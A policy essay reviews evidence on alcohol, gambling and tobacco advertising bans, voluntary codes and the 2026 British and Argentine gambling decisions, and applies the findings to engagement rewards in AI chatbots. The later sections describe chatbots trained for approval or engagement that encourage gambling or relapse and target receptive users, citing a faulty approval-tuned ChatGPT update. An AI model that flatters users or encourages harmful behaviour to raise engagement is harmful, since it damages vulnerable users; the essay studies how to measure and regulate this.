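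The journal also published comments by Jon Nelson, an American economist whose study of 17 countries had found that bans did not reduce drinking. Nelson questioned Rossow's time series analysis and her criticism of his study. Rossow had objected that the study used the wrong starting year for Norway's ban and controlled for an index of alcohol policies that itself included advertising bans. She defended her analysis and her objections in a reply. The objection about the index is serious because a model that controls for a score containing the ban can attribute the ban's effect to the score. Bartlett and McCambridge (2024), in *Managing disruption*, say that Nelson had received funding from a body financed by the alcohol industry, but add that their analysis is not a criticism of his economics or integrity.

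The World Health Organization calls a ban on alcohol marketing one of its "best buys", health policies it considers cost-effective and fairly easy to introduce. Manthey, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024), in *Restricting alcohol marketing to reduce alcohol consumption*, concluded that the evidence does not support that label. Of the 11 studies they found, six showed no significant change in drinking. Two of the more reliable ones showed an increase. The studies that found a fall, including Rossow's, had a moderate to critical risk of bias. But counting significant results can overlook useful effects, because a ban that cut drinking by 5% would be worth having, and a study of one province over a few years could easily fail to detect that cut and be counted as a null result.

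A year later, a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer reached the opposite conclusion. In *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, Gapstur, Mariosa and colleagues (2025) found "sufficient evidence" that strong bans, meaning those that cover at least one major type of media for all alcoholic drinks, reduce drinking. They relied on four studies, including Rossow's. Two of the others compared groups of rich countries and linked bans to 3.8% and 8.6% less drinking, although the 8.6% figure was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

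The last of the four concerns a 14-month ban in British Columbia. Snowdon counts the ban as a failure because drinking did not fall. Gapstur and colleagues count it as a success because drinking rose significantly in a similar province without a ban. Comparing the two provinces is the better method, but a significant rise in one and an unclear change in the other do not prove that the changes differed. Jürgen Rehm co-wrote both the review that found the evidence insufficient and the one that found it sufficient, so the dispute is at least partly about standards of proof.

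### What a short study of total drinking can miss

Casswell (2024), a New Zealand alcohol researcher, replied to Manthey and colleagues in a letter and then, with four others, in a longer commentary. She first objects that most of the 11 studies examined partial bans. If companies can move their promotion elsewhere, exposure may hardly change, so the study measures the effect of a weak law rather than of less exposure.

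Casswell, Babor and colleagues (2024), in *Normative value of 'best buys'*, add that the effects of advertising build up over years and fade slowly. They concede that in a rich country where most adults drink, marketing is unlikely to raise that share further. But young people reach drinking age every year, and the industry needs some of them to become heavy drinkers. Marketing also makes alcohol seem ordinary, which may weaken public support for taxes and limits on sales. A study of total sales in the first few years after a ban would miss most of these effects.

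A made-up case shows how long the delay could be. Suppose a country has a million regular gamblers, and 100,000 people turn 18 each year. With advertising, 20% of them take up gambling, and without it 18% do. A ban prevents 2,000 people from starting each year. After one year the number of gamblers is 0.2% lower than it would have been, too small a difference for any survey to detect. After ten years the ban has kept 20,000 people from starting, and the number of gamblers is roughly 2% lower.

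Casswell's objections explain why past studies might have missed a real effect, but they don't prove that one exists. An effect that takes decades and works partly through public attitudes is also very hard to disprove. Manthey and colleagues have since come somewhat closer to Casswell's position. According to Public Health Scotland, they clarified that the lack of direct evidence does not refute the case for bans, and that comprehensive, well-enforced bans will probably bring long-term health benefits at low cost. A fair forecast for total drinking within a few years of a ban is between no change and a fall of about 10%.

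### Lithuanian teenagers

If promotion mainly recruits new drinkers, teenagers should respond more than adults. *Full alcohol marketing ban and adolescent drinking patterns* (Correia, Manthey and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Lithuania's 2018 ban. It compared 15- and 16-year-olds in Lithuania with those in Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia and Poland, using school surveys from 2007, 2011, 2015 and 2019. The 84,189 students reported how many times they had been drunk in the past year. In Lithuania the average fell from 2.31 times in 2007, the highest of the six countries, to 0.73 in 2019, the lowest.

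The researchers used difference-in-differences, adjusting for each country's other alcohol policies and for the students' habits and access to alcohol. Their headline estimate is a 35% reduction in how often students got drunk, but other versions of the analysis give different answers:

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in frequency of drunkenness |
|---|---|
| Full ban against the weakest marketing rules in the sample | 35% |
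| Full ban against anything less | 44% |
| Full ban against the weakest rules, leaving age limits out of the model | 21% |
| Lithuania in 2019, with the ban and without it | 28% |

The last row is the most useful for judging what Lithuania gained from the ban, since the country already had some marketing rules before 2018. It is based on the model's prediction that students would have been drunk 1.31 times a year without the ban and 0.94 times with it. The paper's abstract gives a wider gap, 1.28 compared with 0.73. The ban had smaller effects on other outcomes, reducing how often students drank by 12% and binge drinking by 18%.

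The main difficulty is that Lithuania changed several alcohol policies at once. On the day the ban began, it also raised the drinking age from 18 to 20 and shortened shop hours for alcohol. *The Comprehensive Alcohol Advertising Ban in Lithuania* (Galkus, Lange and colleagues, 2022) adds that taxes had risen by 28% on spirits and 111% on beer and wine between 2016 and 2017. Correia and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these policies by scoring each one, but in their model stricter age limits were associated with more drunkenness. That association is probably wrong, and if so, the model overstates how much the other policies reduced drunkenness. Leaving age limits out reduces the estimate to 21%, but this may attribute to the ban some of the benefits of the higher drinking age.

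The sample also covers only six countries, though it includes many students. Only one of those countries, Lithuania, had a full ban, and only in one survey. Anything else that changed in Lithuania between 2015 and 2019 could affect the result, so the uncertainty is much wider than the published margin of 23% to 44% for the headline figure.

The study still provides better evidence on young people than any earlier study of a ban. Public Health Scotland describes another study, of total alcohol consumption in Poland and the three Baltic countries, including Lithuania, that found no significant effect of marketing restrictions. Both results could be right if advertising has little effect on adults who already drink and a larger effect on people who are just starting to drink.

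### Betting during the World Cup

The best evidence on people who already use a product comes from gambling. Two free television channels in the United Kingdom divided the matches of the 2022 men's soccer World Cup between them: ITV, which sells advertising, and the BBC, which does not. *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2026) used this split as a natural experiment. The study followed 365 men in England, aged 18 to 45, through the 48 group-stage matches. Each morning the men looked up the previous day's bets in their betting accounts and entered them in a survey, without knowing the purpose of the study.

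ITV showed four to six betting advertisements per match, mostly in the pre-match program, because the industry's own code bans them from five minutes before the match until five minutes after. The researchers compared each man's betting during ITV matches with his betting during BBC matches, so lasting differences between the men cannot explain the result. The men bet 16% more often within an hour of the match when it was on ITV, and 24% more often within ten minutes of it.

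McGrane and colleagues also report that the men's odds of betting at all were 22% to 33% higher during ITV matches. The probability of betting rose by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, though the smallest increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Attributing the difference to advertising requires four assumptions. The first is that betting advertisements differed between the channels, which they clearly did. The second is that neither viewers nor bookmakers could choose which channel showed a match, which is equally safe to assume.

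The assumption that the two sets of matches were otherwise alike is less certain, because the broadcasters divided them by negotiation rather than at random. The sets were similar on the measures available. ITV had 12 of the most-watched matches and the BBC had 11, and the average gap in world ranking between the teams was 20.7 places on ITV and 21.2 on the BBC. But the advertising varied only from match to match, and there were only 48 matches, so a few unusually exciting games on ITV could account for much of the difference. The channels also differed in other ways, such as their presenters and the breaks for other advertisements, which give viewers time to pick up a phone.

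The last assumption is that bookmakers did not make up for the missing television advertisements during BBC matches, for example by sending customers more messages. If they did, the true effect of television advertising is larger than the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because a man with a fixed weekly budget might bet more during ITV matches and less during BBC ones. Advertising would then have changed when he bet but not how much. The design cannot rule this out, so the researchers' suggestion that advertising raises overall gambling goes a little further than their data.

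The sample also limits who the result applies to. McGrane and colleagues invited 1,000 people from an online research panel and chose the 400 who bet on soccer most often. Those who completed the study placed an average of ten bets a week and spent £78. The study excluded women and anyone who reported a history of gambling problems, although 11% of the participants scored in the highest risk category on a standard questionnaire. The researchers call their results exploratory. The size of the effect may be different for occasional gamblers, but the finding is good evidence that advertising can prompt regular gamblers to bet within minutes.

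### Why existing users and future users need different studies

The World Cup study could not have detected anyone taking up gambling, because every participant already bet. It would also miss any effect that outlasts a match. A man watching a match on the BBC had already seen years of betting advertisements. If they still influenced him, he bet more during matches on both channels, so comparing the channels would not reveal that effect. Studies that switch exposure on and off for the same people can measure quick effects well, but they capture little of any slow effect.

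To measure uptake, researchers need to recruit people who have not yet started and follow them for years. The useful outcomes are whether and at what age a person first gambles, and whether a habit develops. Researchers should compare groups who grew up with different amounts of promotion for reasons outside their control. Even the Lithuanian study falls short of this, because its 2019 students had lived under the ban for little more than a year, after a childhood with alcohol advertising.

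Studies that follow young people over time without such a natural experiment usually find that those who see more alcohol promotion are more likely to start drinking. Smith and Foxcroft reviewed these studies in *The effect of alcohol advertising, marketing and portrayal on drinking behaviour* and warned that other differences between the young people could explain the result. Long studies are suited to the right question, but these lack the clean comparison of the World Cup study. So far, no study of alcohol or gambling advertising has combined long follow-up with such a comparison.

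A regulator should therefore forecast short-run and long-run effects separately. It would be a mistake to multiply a 16% short-run effect over ten years, or to conclude from flat sales in the first year that a ban has failed.

### What counts as exposure to an AI's encouragement

For AI output, exposure is the number of times a person receives content that promotes harmful behavior in a set period, such as a month. A chatbot's reply counts when the user opens it, and an AI-written post counts when it appears on the user's screen. A harmful draft that a filter blocks does not count.

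For a chatbot, the average exposure is a simple product:

exposure per user = replies read per user × share of replies that encourage harm

An engagement reward can increase both the number of replies people read and the share that encourage harm, but safety tests usually measure only the share. Suppose that users of a chatbot trained with such a reward read 200 replies a month, of which 0.1% encourage harm, or 0.2 harmful replies per user. Without the reward, they read 160 replies, of which 0.05% encourage harm, or 0.08 per user. Removing the reward halves the harmful share but reduces exposure to harmful replies by 60%, because users also read fewer replies.

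The average doesn't show how harmful replies are distributed among users. If a service with a million users produces 10,000 harmful replies in a month, it may be sending one to each of 10,000 people or 50 to each of 200 people. A chatbot that singles out receptive users would produce the second pattern, which is probably much more dangerous. A company should therefore report how many users received at least one harmful reply, how many received ten or more, and on how many separate days. This requires drawing a random sample of users and checking a whole month of each person's conversations, because a random sample of replies would rarely include two from the same person.

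Studies based on chatbot logs avoid one weakness of the alcohol research, because they don't rely on people remembering what they saw. But reverse causation is a bigger problem for them. A beer advertisement reaches people who did not ask for it, while a chatbot mostly encourages gambling when a user has brought it up. Users who receive such encouragement will therefore gamble more than other users even if it has no effect on them. Comparing the two groups would repeat the error that Snowdon criticizes, even though the data are better.

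The logs also don't usually show what users do after a conversation. A company can see that its chatbot told a man to place another bet, but usually not whether he did. Researchers could ask volunteers to report their bets daily from their betting accounts, as McGrane and colleagues did, and, with their consent, match these reports to their conversations.

### Natural experiments with AI products

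AI companies often change their products, and some of those changes affect users who did not choose them. Staggered releases are the most promising case. If a company gives a new model to another tenth of its users each week, those still waiting are a comparison group, as long as the order is random or at least unrelated to behavior. Choosing the order by who pays or who volunteers for early access would bias the comparison. Researchers should compare users by the version the company assigned to them, regardless of how much they used it, as McGrane and colleagues compared matches by channel rather than by who said they had watched.

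The comparison can also give an effect per exposure. Suppose users who gamble receive 0.5 encouragements and place 10.3 bets a month when they have the new model, and receive 0.2 encouragements and place 10.0 bets when they have the old one. The extra 0.3 encouragements come with 0.3 extra bets, or one extra bet per encouragement. This calculation assumes that the new model affects betting only through encouragement. If it is also better at explaining odds, some of the extra bets may have come from that.

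When few users are exposed to a harm, a study needs a very large sample to detect its effect. Suppose that 5% of users would relapse into an addiction in a given period, and that 1% of users receive harmful encouragement that doubles their risk. The overall relapse rate would rise only from 5% to 5.05%, and detecting that difference reliably would take about three million users in each group. Among people who have told the chatbot about an addiction, the share receiving encouragement might be 20%. Their relapse rate would then rise from 5% to 6%, and about 8,000 people in each group would be enough. Studying people likely to encounter the harm is more practical than studying everyone, and finding no effect among all users would be very little evidence that the encouragement is harmless.

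Researchers could make a comparison like the Lithuanian one by setting changes in Australia, California and New York after their 2025 rules on companion chatbots against changes in similar places without such rules. Like Correia and colleagues, they would have few places to compare, and other policies would be changing at the same time. A place may also pass a law because its residents are already turning against a product. Snowdon gives an example of this problem from a study of 13 countries, which linked strict marketing rules to a higher share of people who never drink. The link almost disappeared when Turkey was excluded, where religion probably explains both the rules and the abstention. An AI company may also respond to one country's law by changing its product everywhere, in which case the comparison would show no difference between countries even if the law had worked.

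Removing a feature, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, lets researchers make a clear before-and-after comparison. If every user loses the feature on the same day, the study, like Rossow's, cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Removing the feature in stages solves this. Researchers also learn more from a removal about existing users than about future ones, since people who formed a habit while the feature was available may keep it. To study uptake, researchers could compare people who joined shortly before the removal with people who joined shortly after, and follow both groups for a year or more.

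A company can do better than any of these by randomly choosing a small share of new users and giving them a model trained without the engagement reward. If it kept them on that model for two years, the comparison would cover both quick and slow effects. The experiment would also be easier to justify than most experiments on harm, because it would withhold a suspected cause of harm from some users and expose no one to a new one. A regulator that is unsure whether to restrict a reward could require this experiment first. One that has already decided to restrict it could phase in the rule by randomly chosen groups of users, following the advice Siegfried and colleagues gave governments in 2014.

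## Choosing how broad and how binding a restriction should be

A restriction reduces exposure only in the places it covers. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, companies could still advertise in magazines and on billboards. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide how many channels it should cover, and whether to make it law or trust the industry to follow a code. The tobacco research mostly concerns how broad rules should be, while the British argument over gambling advertising in 2026 was also about who should write and enforce the rules.

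### Why economists expected partial bans to fail

Economists begin with the advertising response function, which shows how much people buy at each level of advertising. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) describes a curve that rises and then flattens. The first billboard in a town persuades more people than the hundredth, and eventually another billboard makes no difference. Returns also diminish within each medium, so a company shut out of one medium can move its money to the others and lose only part of the benefit.

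A simple formula shows the size of the loss. Suppose the sales that advertising creates equal the sum of the square roots of spending in four media:

sales = √a + √b + √c + √d

Suppose sales from each medium equal the square root of what a company spends there. With four media and a budget of 400, the company does best by spending 100 in each, which gives sales of 10 from each, or 40 in total. If the government bans advertising in one medium, the company can spend 133 in each of the other three, and sales fall to 34.6, a loss of 13%. Raising the budget by a third, to 533, restores sales to 40. With only one medium left, the company needs a budget of 1,600, four times the original, to sell as much as before.

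| Media left open | Sales at the original budget | Budget needed to restore sales |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 1 times the original |
| 3 | 87% | 1⅓ times |
| 2 | 71% | 2 times |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times |
| 0 | 0% | No budget is enough |

Each medium that a government closes to advertising costs the company more than the one before, and the last costs as much as the first three together. A government that closed one medium at a time and checked the results after each could easily give up before the last closure, which matters most.

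These percentages apply only to the sales that advertising creates. If advertising accounts for a tenth of all cigarette sales, banning it in one of four media reduces smoking by 1.3%, and banning it in all four reduces smoking by 10%. Most studies would miss the smaller change and report no effect.

The result also depends on how the company sets its budget. If it spends in each medium until another dollar no longer pays for itself, it is already spending as much as is profitable in the three open media. It would therefore keep the money from the fourth, and sales would fall by 25% instead of 13%. Cigarette companies have a reason to move the money instead. According to Saffer, they compete through advertising more than through price, and each company's market share tracks its share of the industry's advertising. A company that saved its television money while its rivals moved theirs to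 billboards would lose customers.

The economist Massimo Motta showed in a theoretical paper that an advertising ban can even increase consumption by strengthening price competition. If advertising mainly makes similar products seem different, it lets companies charge more, so a ban pushes prices down. Motta expected this effect in mature industries where advertising does little to attract new customers. A tax could offset the fall in price, so this is a better argument for combining a ban with a tax than for avoiding bans.

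### What happened to smoking

Researchers have tested the theory by comparing countries over time. *Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) helped establish the usual method, which counts bans in seven media: television, radio, outdoor advertising, print, cinema, shops and sponsorship. Five or more bans count as a comprehensive policy, three or four as a limited policy, and fewer as a weak policy. A "comprehensive" policy can therefore leave two of the seven media without a ban.

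In a study of 22 high-income countries published in 2000, Saffer and Chaloupka estimated that comprehensive advertising bans reduce tobacco consumption by 6.3% and that limited bans have little or no effect. They also predicted that the ban on outdoor advertising in the American tobacco settlement would do little to change advertising spending or smoking.

Their result depends on the years they used. They began with data from 1970 to 1992 and found no consistent effect of either kind of ban, according to Blecher (2008) in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*. They then dropped the years before 1984, when few countries had changed their rules, and found an effect of comprehensive bans in all four of their consumption datasets. Their reason for dropping those years is sensible, but researchers who choose their starting year after seeing the first results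 have more chances to find an effect.

Blecher's own study began in 1990, which avoids that problem, and covered 51 countries, 30 of them developing. Across the whole sample, comprehensive bans reduced smoking and limited bans had no clear effect, as the theory predicts. In the developing countries alone, limited bans also reduced smoking, though by much less than comprehensive ones. But the evidence on limited bans comes from very few countries. Only one of the 30 developing countries had a limited ban in 1990, and none did in 2005, when 63% still had weak rules and 37% had comprehensive ones. Blecher explains that countries with limited bans are usually moving from weak rules to comprehensive ones, so some of the apparent effect of a limited ban may come from the stricter ban that followed it.

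The largest gap between rich and poor countries appears in the National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization's *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control* (2016). Its analysis of 66 countries found that comprehensive bans reduced consumption by 11.7% overall and by 28.3% in low- and middle-income countries. *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decrease Tobacco Use* (2026), a fact sheet from the American advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, collects these and other estimates:

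| Study | Countries | Effect of a comprehensive ban | Effect of a partial ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffer and Chaloupka | 22 high-income | 6.3% less tobacco | Little or none |
| Saffer's second tobacco study | 102 | 8% less | 1% less |
| Blecher | 30 developing | 23.5% less | A smaller reduction |
| National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization | 66 | 11.7% less | None that was statistically significant |

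The studies found that comprehensive bans do more than partial ones, but the studies are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. They cover many of the same countries, and Saffer, Chaloupka and Blecher all worked on the 2016 volume. The study of 102 countries did not adjust for prices or incomes, because Saffer could not get consistent data for so many countries.

### Taxes, smoke-free laws and falling demand

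Comparing each country with itself over time removes lasting differences between countries, such as culture, and adjusting for the year removes worldwide trends. Neither accounts for other laws that take effect at the same time as the advertising ban. Saffer and Chaloupka adjusted for price, as did Blecher, and this accounts for most of the effect of taxes. The adjustment matters because the estimated effect of bans tends to shrink once a model includes price, income and unemployment, as Saffer found.

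Neither study adjusted for smoke-free laws (bans on smoking in workplaces and public places), which also reduce smoking, according to the National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization. This is a modest problem for these two studies, because their data end in 1992 and 2003 and Ireland passed the first full national smoke-free law in 2004. The problem is more serious for later research, because the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty asks its members to adopt both smoke-free laws and advertising bans.

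Studies that ignore other tobacco laws can exaggerate the advantage of comprehensive bans over partial ones. Suppose a comprehensive ban cuts smoking by 4%, a partial ban by 3% and a smoke-free law by 5%. If four in five countries with comprehensive bans also pass a smoke-free law, but only one in five countries with partial bans does, a study that ignores smoke-free laws will report falls of about 8% for comprehensive bans and 4% for partial bans, a gap of four percentage points when the true gap is one.

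The direction of causation is also uncertain. Jon Nelson, the economist who disputed Rossow's estimate for Norway, studied 20 high-income countries from 1970 to 1995 and found no effect of advertising bans. He argued that governments pass bans after smoking has declined, when there are too few smokers left to stop them. His related paper, *Youth smoking prevalence in developed and developing countries* (2003), found that partial or complete bans had little or no effect on youth smoking. Nelson disclosed that he had consulted for a law firm representing the tobacco industry.

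Blecher objects that Nelson's main study did not adjust for year-to-year changes common to all countries, such as shifting attitudes toward cigarettes, and reported some results selectively. But Blecher's data fit part of Nelson's account, since smoking was already higher and falling in many of the countries that adopted strict bans. The bias can also run the other way. In research on alcohol, Saffer and a colleague found that heavier drinking makes a ban more likely, which would make bans look less effective than they are.

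The evidence supports a modest benefit from comprehensive bans on tobacco marketing in rich countries, probably closer to 6% than to 20%. The estimates for poorer countries are larger but less certain. The evidence is thinnest on partial bans, though many summaries treat their effects as settled.

### A review made up mostly of partial bans

The newest review casts some doubt on the claim that partial bans fail. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 studies with about half a million participants. Where bans were in force, the odds of being a smoker were 20% lower and the risk of taking up smoking was 37% lower, but the review found no association between bans and quitting. Most of the studies assessed only partial bans, according to a press release from the review's publisher, the BMJ Group.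 The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids wrongly presents the same figures as the effect of comprehensive bans.

A 20% fall in the odds of smoking means the number of smokers falls by less than 20%. If 25% of people would smoke without a ban, the odds of smoking are 25/75, or 0.33. Reducing those odds by 20% gives 0.27, which means about 21% of people smoke, so the number of smokers falls by about 16%.

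Even 16% may overstate the effect of the bans. Suppose each person who takes up smoking smokes for 30 years, so that new smokers replace a thirtieth of the total each year. If a ban reduces uptake by 37% and has no effect on quitting, the number of smokers falls by about 6% after five years and 12% after ten. Only three of the ten studies of smoking prevalence covered more than ten years. Unless the ten studies looked mainly at young people, among whom uptake matters more, something besides the bans probably contributed to the decline. Most of the studies had no direct comparison group, so a general decline in smoking could appear as an effect of the ban.

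The result on quitting is uncertain. It comes from three studies, and the margin of error runs from 14% lower odds of quitting to 40% higher. Still, a large effect on uptake and a small one on quitting would fit the argument that promotion mainly influences people who have not yet started.

Some of the conflict with the earlier studies may come from different definitions of a comprehensive ban. The BMJ Group reports that only 17 of the 182 members of the tobacco treaty have banned every form of promotion it lists, while the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counts at least 68 countries with comprehensive laws. A ban on five media out of seven is comprehensive by Saffer and Chaloupka's method but partial by the strict standard, so the two groups of studies may be classifying some of the same laws differently.

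A partial ban can also work if it closes the right medium. The square-root example treats all media as equal, but a sponsorship deal with a soccer club may reach more teenagers than every magazine in the country, so closing that one channel could reduce exposure more than closing three others. Saad and colleagues' evidence is too weak to prove that partial bans work well, but together with Blecher's result it is enough to reject the claim that they never do. A drafter who can't get a comprehensive rule should restrict the channel that accounts for most of the exposure among people at risk, even if another would be easier to restrict.

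### Voluntary codes and laws

A voluntary code can fail because companies break it or because following it does little to reduce exposure. The violation rate, the share of advertisements that break the code's rules, measures only the first problem. Alcohol codes often restrict what an advertisement may show, and even full compliance with such a code would not limit the number of advertisements. Suppose companies in one country run 1,000 alcohol advertisements and 10% break the code, while companies in another run 100 and 20% break it. The second country has the higher violation rate, but it has 20 offending advertisements instead of 100 and a tenth as many alcohol advertisements overall.

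The British gambling industry's code shows how this happens. It bans betting advertisements only during a televised match and for a few minutes before and after. During the 2022 World Cup, bookmakers could obey it and still reach viewers in the pre-match program, where McGrane and colleagues found most of ITV's betting advertisements.

Focus Gaming News' *UK lawmakers unite to renew push for gambling advertising reforms* describes a report in which two parliamentary groups also accuse the industry of breaching its voluntary codes. Both groups are campaigning for stricter rules, so their accusations are weaker evidence than a count of advertisements. In a House of Commons debate published by Westminster Brief, a member of Parliament who had worked on that campaign called the codes "only partial measures" and said they had not worked. Tobacco in Australia's *The merits of banning tobacco advertising*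 reports that the National Cancer Institute made a similar case in 2008, when it gave the tobacco industry's failure to regulate itself as one of the main arguments for a comprehensive ban.

Companies have a reason to write weak codes even when their managers want less advertising. If one bookmaker stops advertising alone, it loses customers to the others, and any company can refuse to join a voluntary agreement. A law removes this risk because it binds every competitor. Motta's theory implies that companies may even profit from a ban when their advertising mostly takes customers from each other. An industry that says its promotion only moves people between brands should therefore have less to fear from a binding ban than from a voluntary one.

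### The British and Argentine decisions of 2026

Before the Gambling Act 2005, British law allowed only bingo, football pools and lotteries to advertise on television and radio. The gambling industry now spends more than £1 billion a year on advertising, according to UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026). On September 17, 2026, a House of Lords committee recommended ending most gambling advertising.

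The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) calls a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising the most effective way to reduce gambling harm and asks the government to introduce one as soon as practicable. The committee would allow a transition period and exempt advertising at horse and greyhound racecourses, and it leaves open whether the ban should cover lotteries. If the government refuses a full ban, the committee wants targeted rules on the most harmful kinds of promotion.

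The committee also found the current "partially self-regulatory model" insufficient. *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising* (Evans, 2026) reports that the committee wanted the Gambling Commission, a public body, to replace the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's own watchdog, as the main regulator of gambling advertisements. A government could make this change without adopting the near-total ban, because it can choose how broad a rule is separately from how strong its regulator is.

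Industry critics disputed the committee's data, timing and view of the black market, according to *Industry challenges evidence behind Lords' bid for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026). In November the government refused the ban. Its two main reasons, according to *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026), were that a ban would not target the people most at risk and that it could make licensed bookmakers harder to tell from illegal ones.

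The first reason is weak. A comprehensive ban reaches the people most at risk because it reaches everyone, whereas a targeted rule has to identify them first. The real drawback of a full ban is that people who gamble without trouble lose some information about offers. It is fair to ask whether the ban justifies that loss, but the ministers raised a different question. The second reason is more serious, but it depends on whether customers would move to illegal sites, and the committee was not convinced that they would.

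The government did agree to fix a gap in its powers. The Gambling Act lets ministers regulate gambling advertising but restricts that power for online advertisements. A binding law can therefore have the same weakness as a partial ban if it leaves out the medium where promotion is growing. Ministers said they were looking for a suitable bill to close the gap, so it remains open for now.

Argentina chose the broad approach six days after Bjoerck reported the British refusal. On November 26, 2026, its Senate voted 72 to 0 for what Goldsmith (2026), in *Argentina votes unanimously for online gambling ad ban*, calls a near-blanket ban on online gambling advertising. According to MercoPress' *Argentina prohíbe la publicidad de apuestas en línea, incluso en el fútbol* (2026), the law covers television, radio, print, the internet, social media, podcasts, street posters, stadiums and concerts. It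 also covers sponsorship, disguised advertising, and promotion by influencers, athletes and celebrities. It exempts only authorized gambling halls and agencies.

The law took two years to pass after the lower house approved the same text in November 2024. The government has up to 120 days to write the detailed rules, which will set the deadline for soccer clubs to change their sponsorship deals. A researcher who dated the ban from the Senate's vote would count months of ordinary promotion as promotion under the ban and so underestimate its effect. The two countries' opposite choices could make a useful comparison later, though Argentina's law also introduced strict identity checks and payment limits.

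### One app or every surface

For AI, the equivalent of a medium is a surface, a place where people encounter a model's output, such as a companion app, a general-purpose chatbot, a feed or a chat box in a game. A narrow rule might ban engagement rewards only in companion apps. A broad rule would cover every surface where a company uses engagement rewards to train, select or rank output.

Suppose a company uses one model, trained with a reward for thumbs-up clicks, in three products. In a month, users read 6,000 replies that encourage harm in its companion app, 3,000 in its general chatbot and 1,000 in its game. A controlled test shows that removing the reward would halve the harmful replies in each product. A rule for the companion app alone would reduce the total from 10,000 to 7,000 if users stayed where they were. If a third of the companion conversations moved to the general chatbot,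 which still has the reward, and produced as many harmful replies as before, the total would be 8,000. A rule for all three products would reduce the total to 5,000, even if users moved between them.

Breadth probably matters more for AI content than for cigarettes. A tobacco company pays for every new billboard, but an AI company can put a trained model in another product at little extra cost. A company could also collect clicks in a feed, use them as the reward to train a model, and then release that model as a companion. A rule that only prohibits collecting engagement signals inside companion apps would miss this, so the rule should cover any model trained on that reward, wherever the company collected the clicks.

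However, the tobacco evidence does not justify banning every engagement reward. A cigarette advertisement has little value to the public beyond the information in it, so smokers lose little from a comprehensive ban. User feedback is more useful. A company may learn from a thumbs-down that its chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine or wrote code that does not run. Banning all user feedback could make some products less safe.

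A better rule would cover a broad range of surfaces but prohibit only a few practices. For example, it could ban rewards based on approval, conversation length or return visits wherever a chatbot discusses personal matters, while allowing feedback on factual errors. A company could apply to exempt a coding assistant by showing, in a controlled test, that the reward did not increase harmful output there. This follows the French and Argentine approach of banning everything by default and listing the exceptions, so new surfaces are covered from the start.

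A rule for a single feature still makes sense when that feature causes the harm by itself. If a companion app's unprompted messages draw people back at night, the company can switch them off without retraining the model. But the rule should cover such messages in all the company's apps, just as a ban on cigarette billboards should cover every street.

Voluntary commitments are useful while legislators are still working out definitions, because companies can adopt them quickly and know their own systems best. OpenAI already says it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. But the company could change that policy at any time, and outsiders cannot check it against the training records. The commitment also does not cover optimizing for user approval, which was the reward behind the faulty ChatGPT update of 2025. A competitor that made no such promise might gain users, which would put pressure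 on OpenAI to weaken its own. These are good reasons to make the promise a legal duty for all large providers, and a company already keeping it would lose little.

A government that phases in a broad rule one group of users at a time should protect each group on every surface as soon as the rule applies to them. Starting with one surface for everyone would repeat the mistake of banning advertising in one medium at a time, and disappointing early results could end the policy before it had been properly tried.

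## Protecting children and other users at higher risk

British ministers refused a full ban on gambling advertising partly because it would not target the people most at risk. Rules that do target a vulnerable group, mostly children, have existed for a long time, with disappointing results. Many only stop companies from reaching children more than they reach adults, so children can still see about as much promotion as adults do.

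### Joe Camel and the 1998 tobacco settlement

In 1987 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds began advertising Camel cigarettes with the cartoon character Joe Camel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, later alleged that the company wanted to make the brand appeal to younger smokers. Camel's share of the under-18 market rose from less than 3% to more than 13% by 1993, according to FTC figures reported in Minnesota Daily's *Commission moves to snuff out Joe Camel* (1997).

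Camel's larger share of child smokers does not prove that more children smoked, because some of them might otherwise have smoked Marlboro. The FTC decided in 1994 that it had too little evidence for a case. It brought one in 1997 by a three-to-two vote, and both dissenters still found the evidence insufficient. By then Joe Camel had appeared in cigarette advertisements for ten years. A regulator that must prove harm from each campaign or chatbot will usually act late.

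The 1998 settlement between 46 states and the four largest tobacco companies banned cartoon characters and outdoor advertising, as ABC News' *Study: Tobacco Firms Still Target Youths* reports, and prohibited the companies from aiming advertisements at anyone under 18. It still allowed them to advertise in magazines.

In *Statement of Charles King III*, King (2002) told a Senate subcommittee that spending on advertisements for 15 cigarette brands in 38 magazines rose by 33% in 1999, the first year after the settlement. He and a colleague, Michael Siegel, had tracked the advertisements from 1995 to 2000. In the two years after the settlement, advertisements for the three brands most popular with young smokers still reached an average of more than 80% of 12- to 17-year-olds. Reach counts everyone who had at least one chance to see an advertisement, so the share who noticed one was probably smaller.

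In September 2000 Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, stopped advertising in magazines with many young readers. King and Siegel estimated that if this policy had covered every magazine with more than 15% young readers or more than 2 million of them for a full year, Marlboro advertisements would still have reached over 57% of young people through other magazines. Researchers at the University of Chicago proposed banning tobacco advertisements in all magazines as the best way to reduce children's exposure, according to UChicago Medicine's *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement* (2002).

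*Tobacco companies target youths with magazine advertising* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2008) reports that young people's exposure to tobacco advertising in magazines eventually fell, although companies concentrated their advertising on the brands that young smokers buy. In *Post-MSA exposure and targeting of teens with magazine advertising for tobacco products*, Alpert (2006) measured how far the companies favored young readers, using an index that equals 100 when 12- to 17-year-olds see as many advertisements as the general population. The index averaged 108 from 1998 to 2004.

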